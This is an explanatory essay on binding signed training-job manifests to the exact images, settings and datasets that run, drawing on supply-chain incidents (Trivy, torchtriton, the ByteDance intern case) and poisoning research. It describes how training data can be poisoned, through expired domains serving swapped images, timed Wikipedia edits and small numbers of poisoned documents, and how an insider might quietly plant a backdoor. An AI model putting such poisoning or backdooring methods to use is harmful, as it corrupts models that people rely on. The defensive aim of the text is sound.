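# Binding an approved training-job manifest to the code and data that actually execute

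## What does an approver of a training job sign, and what then runs?

A training job produces or changes a machine-learning model. It runs a program over a large body of data, on one machine or thousands, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Large jobs occupy expensive processors for weeks. They may use data that only a few people are allowed to access, and the resulting model may reach millions of users. An organisation can therefore require certain people, the approvers, to agree before a job starts. The approvers read and sign a manifest, a document that lists what the job will run and use.

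A training job consists of files that machines copy over a network and load into memory. A manifest that was accurate on the day of approval can be wrong on the day of execution, because somebody swapped a file on purpose or a routine update replaced it. Binding the manifest to the job means ensuring that a job that departs from the approved manifest either cannot start or leaves evidence of the difference. Security engineers have built tools for parts of this problem, mostly for ordinary software, and practice in machine learning lags behind. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a position paper on how companies assemble large language models, says that claims about a model's data, code and build environment are "rarely cryptographically bound to the artifacts they describe", but gives no figure for how rarely.

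### From submission to saved weights

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune its language model, which has 8 billion parameters (weights), to answer customers' questions. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a narrower set of data. An engineer writes the training program and keeps it in a code repository, which records each saved version as a commit. The program depends on other people's software, mainly PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training models. To give every machine the same versions, a build server packs the program and the libraries it uses into a container image, a packaged file system from which a machine can start the job. The build server gives the image a tag, a readable name such as `trainer:v4`, and uploads it to a registry, which stores images and serves them on request.

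The engineer then submits the job, specifying the image, the command that starts the program, the settings (configuration values, command-line arguments and environment variables that change what the code does), the dataset, and the checkpoint to start from (a saved copy of the model's weights). A scheduler, the program that allocates the company's machines, queues the job. Once enough machines are free, each of these worker machines fetches the image from the registry, unpacks it and runs the start command. The program loads the checkpoint into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), reads the dataset one batch at a time and adjusts the weights after each batch. It periodically saves a new checkpoint so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run, and the last checkpoint is the finished model.

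Approval happens after the engineer submits the job and before it starts. The engineer has named the code and data by then, but the worker machines haven't fetched any of it. If four workers each pull `trainer:v4` from the registry, and someone moves the tag to a new image between the second and third pulls, half the job can end up running different code from the other half.

### Digests and signatures

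The usual way to refer to a file without relying on its name is a digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file's exact contents. The most common such function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, which people write as 64 hexadecimal characters. Here are its results for the word "hello" and for the same word with a capital letter:

```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
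Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

Changing one letter in a file produces an unrelated digest, and so does changing one number in a 16-gigabyte checkpoint. A single processor core can hash a file that size in roughly ten to thirty seconds. To alter a file and still match an already recorded digest, an attacker would have to try about 2<sup>256</sup> variants. An insider who prepares a harmless file and a harmful one together, shows the approvers the harmless one and swaps them later has an easier task, but it still takes about 2<sup>128</sup> computations, far more than any computer can do. Hash functions can become less secure as attacks improve. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same digest under SHA-1, an older function that the version-control program Git still uses by default to identify commits.

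A single digest can also cover a folder. A program lists each file and its digest in an index, then computes the digest of the index. Changing any file changes its entry, and therefore the index's digest, so 64 characters can identify terabytes of data.

To sign a manifest *m*, the approver's computer calculates its digest *H(m)* and combines that with the approver's secret private key to produce a signature. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check the signature against a copy of the manifest, and the check passes only if the copy is identical to *m*. A valid signature therefore shows that whoever held the private key signed exactly this text. If the text contains the digest of an image, the signature also covers every file in that image. If it contains only the tag `trainer:v4`, the signature covers the tag but not the files in the image.

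### Between the check and the use

Even with honest people and sound cryptography, a thing can change between the moment someone checks it and the moment a program uses it. Security engineers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the textbook case, the gap lasts milliseconds. A program confirms that a user may open a file, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement.

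In a training job, the gap between approval and use can last days. On Monday an approver downloads `trainer:v4`, reads the code and signs the manifest. On Tuesday a colleague fixes a bug, rebuilds the image and uploads it under the same tag, as engineers often do. On Thursday the scheduler finds free machines and the job starts running code that the approver has never seen. The signature still verifies because the text of the manifest hasn't changed. On Saturday one machine breaks down, and its replacement downloads the image again and may get a different version. The program reads the dataset throughout the run, so the data has no single moment of use.

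To help ensure that the approved job is the one that runs, a company can forbid changes after approval, for instance with a registry that prevents existing tags from being moved. It then depends on whoever administers the registry. It can instead repeat the check when the code and data are used, but this works only if the approvers signed something precise enough to compare against.

### An invented manifest

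The table below shows two versions of a manifest for the fine-tuning job, a weak one that relies on names and a strong one that relies on contents. The job, names and shortened digests are all invented.

| Field | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Image | `trainer:v4` | `trainer@sha256:7c1e…b09d` |
| Start command | `bash run.sh` | `python /app/train.py --settings /run/settings.json`, with no further arguments |
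| Settings | `finetune.yaml` in the team's folder | `sha256:e48a…5f13`, for one file with every setting and environment variable written out |
| Dataset | `support-chats/latest` | `sha256:03bd…c7a2`, for an index of 240 files and their digests |
| Starting checkpoint | `base-8b` | `sha256:d95f…2e60`, for an index of the checkpoint's files |
| Permitted network destinations | the internal network | the dataset store, the checkpoint store and the log server |
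| Compute limit | the team's quota | 4 machines with 8 GPUs each for 48 hours, or 1,536 GPU-hours |
| Output location | the team's shared folder | `support-8b/run-0412`, a new folder that accepts no overwriting |
| Approvers | the research lead | the safety lead and the infrastructure lead, each with a public key; both must sign |
| Expiry | none | the job must start by 11 December 2026, 18:00 UTC |

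The weak version is realistic. It is easy to read, and an approver who knows the team will recognise every name in it. Nobody can tell from `sha256:7c1e…b09d` what the image does, so in practice a strong manifest needs readable names for people alongside the digests that machines use.

Even in the strong version, digests cover only some of the fields. A program can hash the image, settings, dataset and checkpoint, and the start command is short enough to write out. The network destinations, compute limit and output location restrict what the job can do, so the company's machines have to enforce them while it runs. The expiry date limits the time between check and use. The list of required signers has to come from company policy, because an engineer who filled it in for their own job could name two friends.

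### What a binding requires

A manifest binds a job if it lists everything that influences the run and identifies each item by its contents, and if some mechanism checks each item when the job uses it.

Tan and colleagues list what a company could record about a training run: the datasets, with their digests and sampling rules; the training scripts, configuration and commits; the image digest and the versions of critical libraries; the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds; the accelerator type and driver versions; and, after the run, the start and end times, a checksum of the logs and the digests of the output. Even the strong manifest doesn't cover all of this. It omits the GPU drivers, which belong to the worker machine and sit outside the container image. A different driver version can change the arithmetic slightly. Whether that matters depends on what the approvers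 are worried about, but they can't judge it from a manifest that omits the driver.

Every item in the manifest has to be identified by its contents. If the dataset is listed as `support-chats/latest`, digests for the image and the checkpoint will not stop the model from training on data nobody approved. Tan and colleagues propose that organisations sign their claims and attach them to an artifact's content digest, so that a recipient can confirm that a claim is about the file they have and not another one with the same tag or filename.

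The check at the moment of use is the easiest condition to forget, because a manifest full of digests looks complete. A digest enforces nothing unless a program checks it. Some of this checking is automatic. A worker that requests an image by digest recomputes the digest during the download and rejects a mismatch. But the unpacked files then sit on the worker's disk, where anyone with administrator rights can edit them without changing the digest of the image in the registry. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that acts even earlier. It verifies signatures, scans files and then admits, quarantines or blocks an artifact before it enters the training environment, so it misses any change made after admission. Their paper sets out a plan for measuring the gate's delays and false alarms but reports no results.

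### The ByteDance case

The best-known example of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, but the example is disputed.

In October 2024, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. According to the English wording that Futurism printed, he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team, but had not affected commercial projects, the online business or ByteDance's large models. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that the company called rumours involving 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". The article's headline states $10 million in damages as fact, but its text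 attributes the figure to social media posts.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) summarises an internal notice from November, in which the company accused the former intern of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack his team's training jobs. The notice said he was angry at how the team divided its resources. ByteDance then sued in Beijing for RMB 8 million (about $1.1 million) in damages, RMB 20,000 in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode, which also reported that the intern repeatedly denied involvement. Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, named him as Tian Keyu and described the target as infrastructure for training large language models. That description is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's own statement, or with the projects that his former colleagues later named, which generate images and video.

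The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay ByteDance RMB 500,000 for breach of contract but rejected the company's claims for RMB 8 million in damages and an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. A second 凤凰网 report, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), relays Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the ruling, and adds that Tian forfeits his wages. Tian says the RMB 500,000 equals his three years of intern's pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages.

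What Tian did remains contested. In a podcast on 12 October 2026 he admitted interfering with the programs of one fellow intern, who he said had been shutting down other people's jobs. He said he used a script, written with the help of ChatGPT, to stall or stop that intern's jobs about five times in ten days, and that he touched nobody else's work. Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 characters that gave a very different account. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), a commentary harshly critical of Tian, retells their account. In it, the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and reached the PyTorch code shared by the whole training cluster, as well as the weights of a text encoder (a model that turns written prompts into numbers) that another project relied on. In this account, the faults looked like random hardware or software trouble, and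 in the worst weeks staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked shifts around the clock to find the cause.

The statement says they found it by accident on 30 July, when someone noticed altered PyTorch data-loading code in one machine's container environment. It says the login records showed only the machine's owner and Tian. The commentary counts five named witnesses, while 凤凰网 names three and confirmed from their GitHub pages that two were lead authors on the video project. That confirmation supports the witnesses' identities more than their allegations. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had answered the new claims when 凤凰网 published.

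If Tian's account is right, a manifest would not have helped, because he stopped jobs without changing their contents. The remedy would be to restrict who can stop other people's jobs. If his colleagues are right, a job could have named the correct image and settings and still executed altered library code, because nothing compared the installed files with the ones the team believed it had. According to the statement, the trouble with the text encoder ended when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. If someone had altered the stored file, comparing its digest with the fresh copy's would have revealed the change in about a minute. If altered code had instead changed the weights after loading them, the file digests would have matched, and only a digest of the code could have revealed the change.

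The colleagues also allege that the model Tian offered the team for internal testing was an existing open-source model, not the one he was supposed to be training. If the training job had recorded the digest of each checkpoint it saved, anyone could have compared those digests with that of the model he offered.

The interference lasted about two months according to the company and nearly five according to the colleagues, even though it kept visibly crashing jobs and ruining results. Someone trying to plant a backdoor in a model, or a secret loyalty to themselves, would try to keep training running smoothly, so the team would have no crashes to investigate.

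## How can the code and settings that run differ from those approved?

The strong version of the example manifest identifies the container image by its digest, `trainer@sha256:7c1e…b09d`, which rules out a swapped image. But a job can still download more code after it starts, or take its settings from an unsigned file.

### What an image digest covers

OCI, the Open Container Initiative, maintains the standard format for container images. An image in this format consists of layers, a configuration and an image manifest. Each layer is an archive of files to add to, change in or delete from the layers beneath it. The configuration is a short text file with the default start command and default environment variables. The image manifest, a different document from the manifest that approvers sign, lists the configuration and the layers, each with its size and digest. The digest of this list is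 the image digest. The invented training image might look like this:

```
image manifest    sha256:7c1e…b09d
  configuration   sha256:41fa…e6c2   default command and environment variables
  layer 1         sha256:a90d…3b75   operating system files
  layer 2         sha256:5e22…f8d4   Python, PyTorch and other libraries
  layer 3         sha256:c6b1…097a   /app, the training program
```

If an engineer edits one line of `/app/train.py`, the digests of layer 3 and of the whole image change. The digests of layers 1 and 2 stay the same, so a worker that already has those layers downloads only layer 3.

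An approver who opens the image on a laptop may still be looking at the wrong files. A publisher can offer versions of an image for several processor types under one name by using an image index, a text file that lists one image manifest for each type. Given the digest of the index, a laptop with an Arm processor downloads the Arm version, while a training cluster with x86 processors downloads the x86 version. Nobody can swap either version without changing the index digest, but the approver has to request the version that the workers will run. Rebuilding the image from source doesn't usually help the approver either, because archives record when each file was created, so two builds of the same code normally get different digests.

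### When a tag becomes a digest

A tag is a pointer in the registry to an image manifest, and anyone with permission to upload can point it at a different one. Iradier (2020), in *Attack of the mutant tags!*, lists good reasons to do this. Teams move tags such as `dev` and `prod` as a release advances, and they can move a tag such as `2.0` to each bug-fix release so that users get the fixes without editing anything.

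In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers on a cluster, each worker looks up an image tag separately. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, a worker that already has a copy of an image under the requested name uses that copy by default, unless the tag is `latest`. A worker may therefore run last month's `trainer:v4` even though the approver downloaded this week's and nobody has changed the tag since the approval. An administrator can make workers check the registry every time, but a replacement machine may then get a newer image than the others.

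Requesting the image by digest solves both problems. Kubernetes also accepts a tag and a digest together, as in `trainer:v4@sha256:7c1e…b09d`, but uses only the digest. The tag then serves only as a label for human readers and can be wrong, so an approver who reads only `v4` may be approving version 3.

Google's digester tool can look up an image tag's digest at admission, the step at which a cluster accepts or rejects a submitted job. It works only in the parts of the cluster that an administrator has labelled for it. The tool writes the digest into the job's specification, so all workers fetch the same image. That image may not be the approved one, because the tag may have been pointed at a different image between approval and admission.

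Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* describes the same weakness in a deployment command that looks up tags as it launches the software. It recommends first generating the manifest with digests, then applying it in a separate step. For a training job, the approvers would sign between those two steps, and the cluster would reject any job that still names its image by tag. Binary Authorization, a Google Cloud service that admits only images with a signed approval, already ties each approval to one digest.

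The image's digest doesn't exist until the build server has uploaded the image, and it changes with every build. The engineer therefore has to finish the code before anyone can sign, and even a one-line bug fix after that requires a new approval.

### The Trivy compromise

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans container images for known vulnerabilities. The promotion gate proposed by Tan and colleagues would run this kind of tool on every file before training. On 19 March 2026, attackers with stolen Aqua credentials published a version of Trivy that also stole passwords and keys. On Docker Hub, a large public registry, they pointed the `latest` tag at this version.

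According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), anyone who pulled `latest` between 18:24 UTC on 19 March and 01:36 UTC on 23 March may have received malware. Aqua deleted the malicious image on the first evening, but about five hours later the attackers moved the `latest` tag again. They uploaded more malicious images on 22 March. Docker Hub could not distinguish these uploads from Aqua's own because the attackers used real credentials.

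The attackers also targeted trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs Trivy on GitHub's build servers. According to Microsoft (2026), they moved 76 of its 77 version tags, and all seven tags of a related tool, to malicious commits. After stealing the credentials, the malware ran the real scan, so builds finished with the expected output. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about 3 hours for the Trivy program and about 12 hours for trivy-action.

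A year earlier, on 14 March 2025, attackers had moved all 361 version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, another ready-made build step, to a single malicious commit, according to a message on the Openwall (2025) mailing list. Schneier (2025), in *Critical GitHub Attack*, quoted a report that more than 23,000 code repositories used the step. A reader replied with an estimate that only 218 of them had exposed secrets.

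A digest recorded before the attack would have protected Trivy's users. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* lists people who referenced the image by digest among those not affected. But a manifest prepared on 20 March by looking up `latest` could have contained the digest of the malware, and approvers would have signed it. Docker also warns that pinning a digest is not enough, since it guarantees the same bytes every time without showing who built them. To establish that, a company needs provenance, a signed record of how and from what somebody built the image.

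A second Docker post, *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), describes a case where provenance helped. On 22 April 2026 attackers overwrote five existing tags of KICS, another security scanner. One was `v2.1.20`, so a tag with an exact version number can be overwritten just as `latest` can. Within about half an hour the new image triggered a review at Docker, which found that the image came from a code repository created the day before.

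For a training team, a compromised step on the build server is more worrying than a compromised image, because it can alter the training image before anyone computes its digest. The approvers would then sign for the altered files.

### Code from outside the image

Suppose the approvers sign the right digest and every worker runs that image. The job can still execute code that the image doesn't contain.

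The start command in the weak manifest is `bash run.sh`, and scripts like this often begin by installing packages. pip, Python's standard installer, downloads them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can upload. If the script doesn't name an exact version, pip installs the newest compatible one available at that moment, so two workers that start an hour apart can get different versions. Naming exact versions helps, but those packages may depend on others that the script doesn't list. pip has a stricter mode that requires a digest for every package, including these dependencies, and installs only files that match.

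The code that runs can differ from the code approved if an installer fetches a different package with the same name. This happened with PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly build, a test version published every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers hosted on their own index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index. Pip gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package (PyTorch, 2022). Once imported, it collected the machine's environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server.

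The developers learned of it on 30 December, removed the dependency and registered a dummy package under its new name on PyPI. Their account does not give the number of affected machines. The incident did not affect users of the stable releases. A team that recorded only "PyTorch nightly, 27 December" could not have told from its records which torchtriton it had run. A team that had copied its packages into the image before Christmas and installed nothing when the job started would have been safe.

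A script can also clone a code repository when it starts. A branch such as `main` changes with every new commit, so the manifest has to name a specific commit.

Model repositories are easier to overlook, because people think of them as data. On Hugging Face, a model's repository can include Python files that define the model's structure. Transformers, the company's library for loading models, runs those files if the program sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The program can pin the repository to a particular commit, but the repository's configuration can refer to code in another repository, and the program has to pin that code separately. In the example, the manifest identifies the starting checkpoint by an index of its files. If the index includes Python files, the approvers are also approving code, though they may expect a checkpoint to contain only numbers. Some checkpoint formats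 can also contain code that runs during loading.

Researchers often load code from a shared disk. A cluster can mount an outside folder at any path inside a container, hiding any files the image has there. This lets a researcher edit a program and rerun it without rebuilding the image. If the approved training program is in `/app` and someone mounts `/home/team/src` over it, the job still starts from the approved image and the cluster records the approved digest, but the job runs the code in `/home/team/src` instead.

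Environment variables can have a similar effect. `PYTHONPATH` lists folders that Python searches before its installed libraries, and `LD_PRELOAD` makes Linux load an extra library into each program it starts. Each can determine which code runs, though both look like ordinary settings to an approver.

People with enough access to the cluster can also open a shell inside a running container and change its files. The altered data-loading code that Tian's former colleagues describe could have been changed this way. A company can prevent this by withdrawing permission to open shells in approved jobs, but engineers use those shells to find out why a job on 32 GPUs has frozen.

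Some software accepts new code after launch by design. Ray, a framework that spreads a Python program over many machines, often runs as a cluster that stays up while users submit jobs to it. Ray's *Environment Dependencies* explains that a user can attach a runtime environment to a job that specifies packages to install, a working folder to upload and environment variables to set. An example in Ray's documentation installs the `emoji` package without naming a version. Amazon's AWS guide to running Ray on HyperPod training clusters has an example that fixes the version of pandas but not of scikit-learn.

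According to Ray, a runtime environment can apply to a single task within a job, and can include a container and a function that runs whenever a worker process starts. Approving a Ray cluster's images therefore guarantees very little about what its jobs run. The manifest needs the digest of each job's runtime environment, and that environment must not contain names that could later point to different content. django-ray, a library that connects Ray to the web framework Django, recommends exact package versions and archives that nobody can overwrite.

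### Why an approved image can run an unapproved script

All of these routes work because the image contains Python, an interpreter that reads instructions from a text file and carries them out. If an engineer types `./train.sh`, Linux checks whether that file has permission to execute. For `python train.py`, Linux checks the execute permission of `python` only and treats `train.py` as data for Python to read. A rule that only programs from the approved image may run therefore does not stop an unapproved script, because the program that runs is the approved copy of Python. The same applies to `bash`, which is in most images.

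An image without an interpreter would avoid the problem, but nearly all training code is written in Python, which needs one. Recent versions of Linux offer a partial remedy, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*. Before running a script, an interpreter can ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, whether that file would be allowed to execute. If the `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` switch is on, the interpreter should refuse files that fail the check. If `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` is on, it should refuse commands that somebody types or passes as text. Both are off by default, and interpreters then run everything. The kernel developers recommend turning both on for system services that should run only trusted scripts, as an approved training job should.

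The kernel can't force an interpreter to request this check, so a version of Python that never does so will run any script as before. The check covers only permission to execute, so an edited file that has this permission still passes unless the file system guarantees that its contents are intact. The interpreter also has to request the check on the file it has already opened. If it requests the check on a path, somebody can put another file there before the interpreter reads it, which reopens the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The main drawback for researchers is that they couldn't inspect such a job by typing Python commands into it.

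### Settings that change while the job waits

An image digest covers the default start command and environment variables, but a job doesn't have to use them. According to Kubernetes' *Define a Command and Arguments for a Container*, the command and arguments in the job's specification override those in the image. The arguments can also come from environment variables, which can come from a ConfigMap, a separate cluster object that stores settings. Someone can edit the ConfigMap before the job starts without changing the job's specification.

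Many training programs build their settings in layers, starting with a file of general defaults. A team's file replaces some of those values, an experiment's file replaces more, and values given on the command line override all the files. With Hydra, an open-source library for such layered files, a setting can name the Python function to call, so editing a settings file can change which code runs. Programs may also request values from a server when they start. For example, a team searching for the best learning rate may run a service that gives each job a different one to try.

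Files on a shared disk are a common source of accidental changes. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, copies the job script at submission but not the programs the script calls. If the script contains the line `python /shared/team/train.py` and an engineer edits `train.py` for another experiment while the job is still in the queue, the job will run the edited version.

### Hashing the resolved settings

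The invented fine-tuning job shows why the digest of one settings file isn't enough. Suppose `finetune.yaml` contains a line that includes the team's `base.yaml`, and the start script overrides one value. On Monday the layers combine like this:

| Setting | `base.yaml` | `finetune.yaml` | Start script | Value the program uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | | 0.00001 |
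| Training steps | 4,000 | | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Remove personal data | yes | | | yes |

The approvers read `finetune.yaml`, which doesn't mention personal data, and sign its digest. The job also loads `base.yaml`, which includes a step that removes personal data. A colleague working with synthetic chats, which contain no personal data, later turns that step off. The digest of `finetune.yaml` still matches, so the job runs and trains the company's model on customers' names and addresses.

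In the strong manifest, the digest `sha256:e48a…5f13` belongs to a file that a program produces on Monday by combining all the layers. The file lists every value the job will use, including defaults that nobody chose, so the approvers can read the line "remove personal data: yes". If somebody combines the layers again on Thursday, after Tuesday's edit to `base.yaml`, that line changes to "no" and the digest is different, for instance `sha256:90b2…c6d1`. The cluster should therefore give the job Monday's file instead of combining the layers again. A small launcher in the image should read that file into memory, compute its digest, compare it with the one in the manifest and pass the same bytes to the training program. Tuesday's edit then has no effect on the approved job.

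Using Monday's file also avoids the need for strict formatting rules. Writing a number as 1e-05 instead of 0.00001 changes the file's digest, and so does listing the same settings in a different order. A company that wants to regenerate the file and compare it therefore needs strict rules for the order of the entries and the format of the numbers.

Some values don't exist on Monday because the scheduler doesn't choose the machines until Thursday. When PyTorch trains on several machines, each process needs a number, called its rank, and the address of the machine that coordinates the others. The manifest can list such variables by name and limit their values. The example job runs one process per GPU on 4 machines with 8 GPUs each, so the total number of processes must be 32, each rank must be between 0 and 31, and the address must belong to one of the job's own machines. The manifest should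 not contain passwords, but it can name the stored secret that the job needs.

The launcher should refuse to start if it finds any other variable, although the list of expected ones will be longer than the engineer thinks. In an example in the Kubernetes documentation, a container prints a variable called `KUBERNETES_PORT`, which the cluster, not the job's author, had set. Other tools in the cluster may add variables, folders or whole extra containers during admission, just as digester replaces tags. Kubernetes first runs the tools that edit a job and then the tools that only accept or reject it. The program that compares the job with the signed manifest should run in the second group, so that it checks the final version.

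The comparison has to cover the start command, because a different command would bypass the launcher. Kubernetes runs containers together in groups of one or more, called pods. It doesn't allow changes to a pod's command or arguments after the pod is created, so a comparison made at creation holds for as long as the pod exists. If a machine fails and the cluster creates a new pod, that pod needs its own comparison.

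### What the remedies cost researchers

Most of these gaps have a known remedy, and most of the remedies make it slower to change code.

| Gap | Remedy | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A tag moves, or a worker uses an old copy | Put the image digest in the manifest and the job | A new approval after each build; security fixes no longer arrive by themselves |
| The job installs packages or clones code at start | Vendor the dependencies: copy them into the image at fixed versions | Bigger images, and somebody has to update the copies |
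| A model repository supplies code | Keep a reviewed copy of the weights and code on an internal server | A delay before anyone can try a new model |
| A folder hides the image's files | Allow only the folders listed in the manifest | No quick edits on the shared disk |
| Someone edits files in a running container | Make the image's file system read-only and forbid shells | Harder debugging |
| Ray accepts new code | Put the digest of the runtime environment in the manifest | No improvised tasks on the cluster |
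| Settings come from several places | Sign one resolved file and accept nothing else | A new approval for each changed value |

A read-only file system stops processes in the container from changing the approved files, but it doesn't stop them from running other code. Training programs need somewhere to write temporary data, and Python can run a script from that folder just as it can from `/app`. A read-only file system can also break software that expects to write next to its own code. GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Build Immutable Containers in Kubernetes* starts its image in writable mode to confirm that it works before adding the restriction.

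Blocking outbound network access is the most useful backstop, because it also stops downloads that nobody remembered. A job that tries to install a package when it starts will fail immediately. The block has to cover more than web traffic. The fake torchtriton package sent out stolen files disguised as DNS queries, the requests that computers make to translate a site's name into an address, and many firewalls let these through. Researchers also lose direct access to PyPI, Hugging Face and any outside service they use to track experiments. The company can run internal copies of these sites, but a copy can keep a bad package after the public site has deleted it. After the KICS attack, Docker told users to delete the malicious images from their own mirrors and caches, since a fresh download wouldn't remove them.

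A rebuild usually takes little computing. If the training program is in the last layer, changing a line means building and downloading a few megabytes, while the several gigabytes of PyTorch and GPU libraries are reused. Waiting for two busy people to sign again takes much longer than the rebuild, which gives engineers a reason to leave a mounted folder or an override in place "just in case". A company can shorten the wait by computing the new digest for approvers and showing them only the lines that differ from the last approved job. It can also let small experiments run without a manifest and require one only when a job needs many GPUs or restricted data.

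Engineers then have to move a working experiment into a fixed image, which will expose dependencies they hadn't recorded. A ten-minute trial on one machine, with the network blocked and the file system read-only, will reveal most missing packages before anyone is asked to sign. It won't reveal a download that happens only at the first evaluation, six hours into the run, unless the trial includes an evaluation.

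## How can a training dataset be tied to the approval?

The strong manifest identifies the training data by `sha256:03bd…c7a2`, the digest of an index that lists 240 files of customer chats with a digest for each. A worker downloads an image once, and a launcher can check a settings file quickly. A dataset is harder to keep fixed because it may be too big to copy to every machine, and other teams may be adding to it.

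### How data changes under a fixed name

Suppose the company keeps its chats in cloud storage under `support-chats/latest`, and a program adds the previous day's chats every night. If the approvers sign a job on Monday and the scheduler starts it on Thursday, the job trains on three days of chats that no approver could have seen. Many storage services also let anyone with write access replace a file without changing its name. The company can avoid both problems by writing each night's version to a new folder and forbidding overwriting.

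If a customer asks the company to delete their chats after approval and the law requires it to comply, the files will no longer match the signed index. The company can request a new approval, or it can write the manifest to permit removals from the start. If the index lists a digest for every chat instead of every file, a program can confirm that the training dataset is the approved dataset minus certain chats, with nothing added. The manifest should then cap the number of removals, because deleting every chat in which a customer complains, for example, would also change the model.

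Preprocessing can also cause drift. Before training, a program strips personal data from the raw chats, drops duplicates and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A second run on the same raw chats can give a different result if somebody has updated the filter or if parallel workers finish in a different order. The manifest should therefore contain the digest of the files that the training program opens, because a digest of the raw chats alone doesn't identify them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes an early Microsoft design that adds a signed record linking each processed dataset to its source files. A reviewer can then trace the data, although the record alone doesn't prove that the conversion was correct.

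A model's training data can change while every file stays the same, because many jobs draw on several datasets at set rates. Suppose 230 of the 240 files contain ordinary chats, and the other 10 contain examples in which the assistant refuses to reveal another customer's account details. In the approved job, one training example in ten is a refusal. If someone changes that rate to one in a thousand, all 240 digests still match, but the model trains on a hundredth as many refusals. A filter that skips some records during loading can have the same effect. The resolved settings file that the approvers sign should therefore include the mixing rates and filters.

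In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use a manifest that sets a quota for each data source. Their system produces a cryptographic proof that every pass over the data kept to the quotas. They report no violations in their tests. Proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds, even when the job adjusts only a small add-on to the model. At that speed, proving the example job's 6,000 steps one after another would take 28 to 52 hours.

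### Datasets that are only lists of addresses

To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, the publisher of an image dataset may release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and leave users to download the images themselves. LAION-5B is a list of about five billion such pairs. A digest of the list covers the addresses but not the images. LAION's publishers at one point released hashes, but they computed them from the text of each address and caption, not from the images.

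Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an outsider could change the images in a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses. Once a domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers studied ten datasets and calculated that less than $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few domains for each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

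New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M's publishers spent nearly a year collecting its list of images, so on the day of its release, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000. To test whether so few images could matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs of real attacks of this kind and found none.

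Their other attack was on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles that many language datasets include. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot program reads the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before the program reaches it. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot if Wikipedia did not limit the number of edits or block the attacker.

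Six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 digests of the images, and the researchers added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, to check them. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no digests. Publishing digests hadn't helped much in the past. Two older collections of face images came with them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them.

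Strict checking also discards a lot of data. Conceptual Captions 3M listed the addresses of 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those matched the 2018 copy. Re-encoding or resizing an image changes its digest, so a strict check discards harmless images along with any poisoned ones. Digests that tolerate small visual changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match such a digest.

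A company can avoid most of this by downloading the images once, computing digests of its own copy and training only from that copy. This keeps the data fixed after approval, but it doesn't remove poison that was already in the download, such as an attacker's edit in a Wikipedia snapshot. Similarly, a digest looked up during the Trivy attack could have pinned the malware.

### How few documents matter

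Swapping even a few hundred records among millions may be enough to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same as models get larger. Until recently, researchers expressed the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would need to supply more documents.

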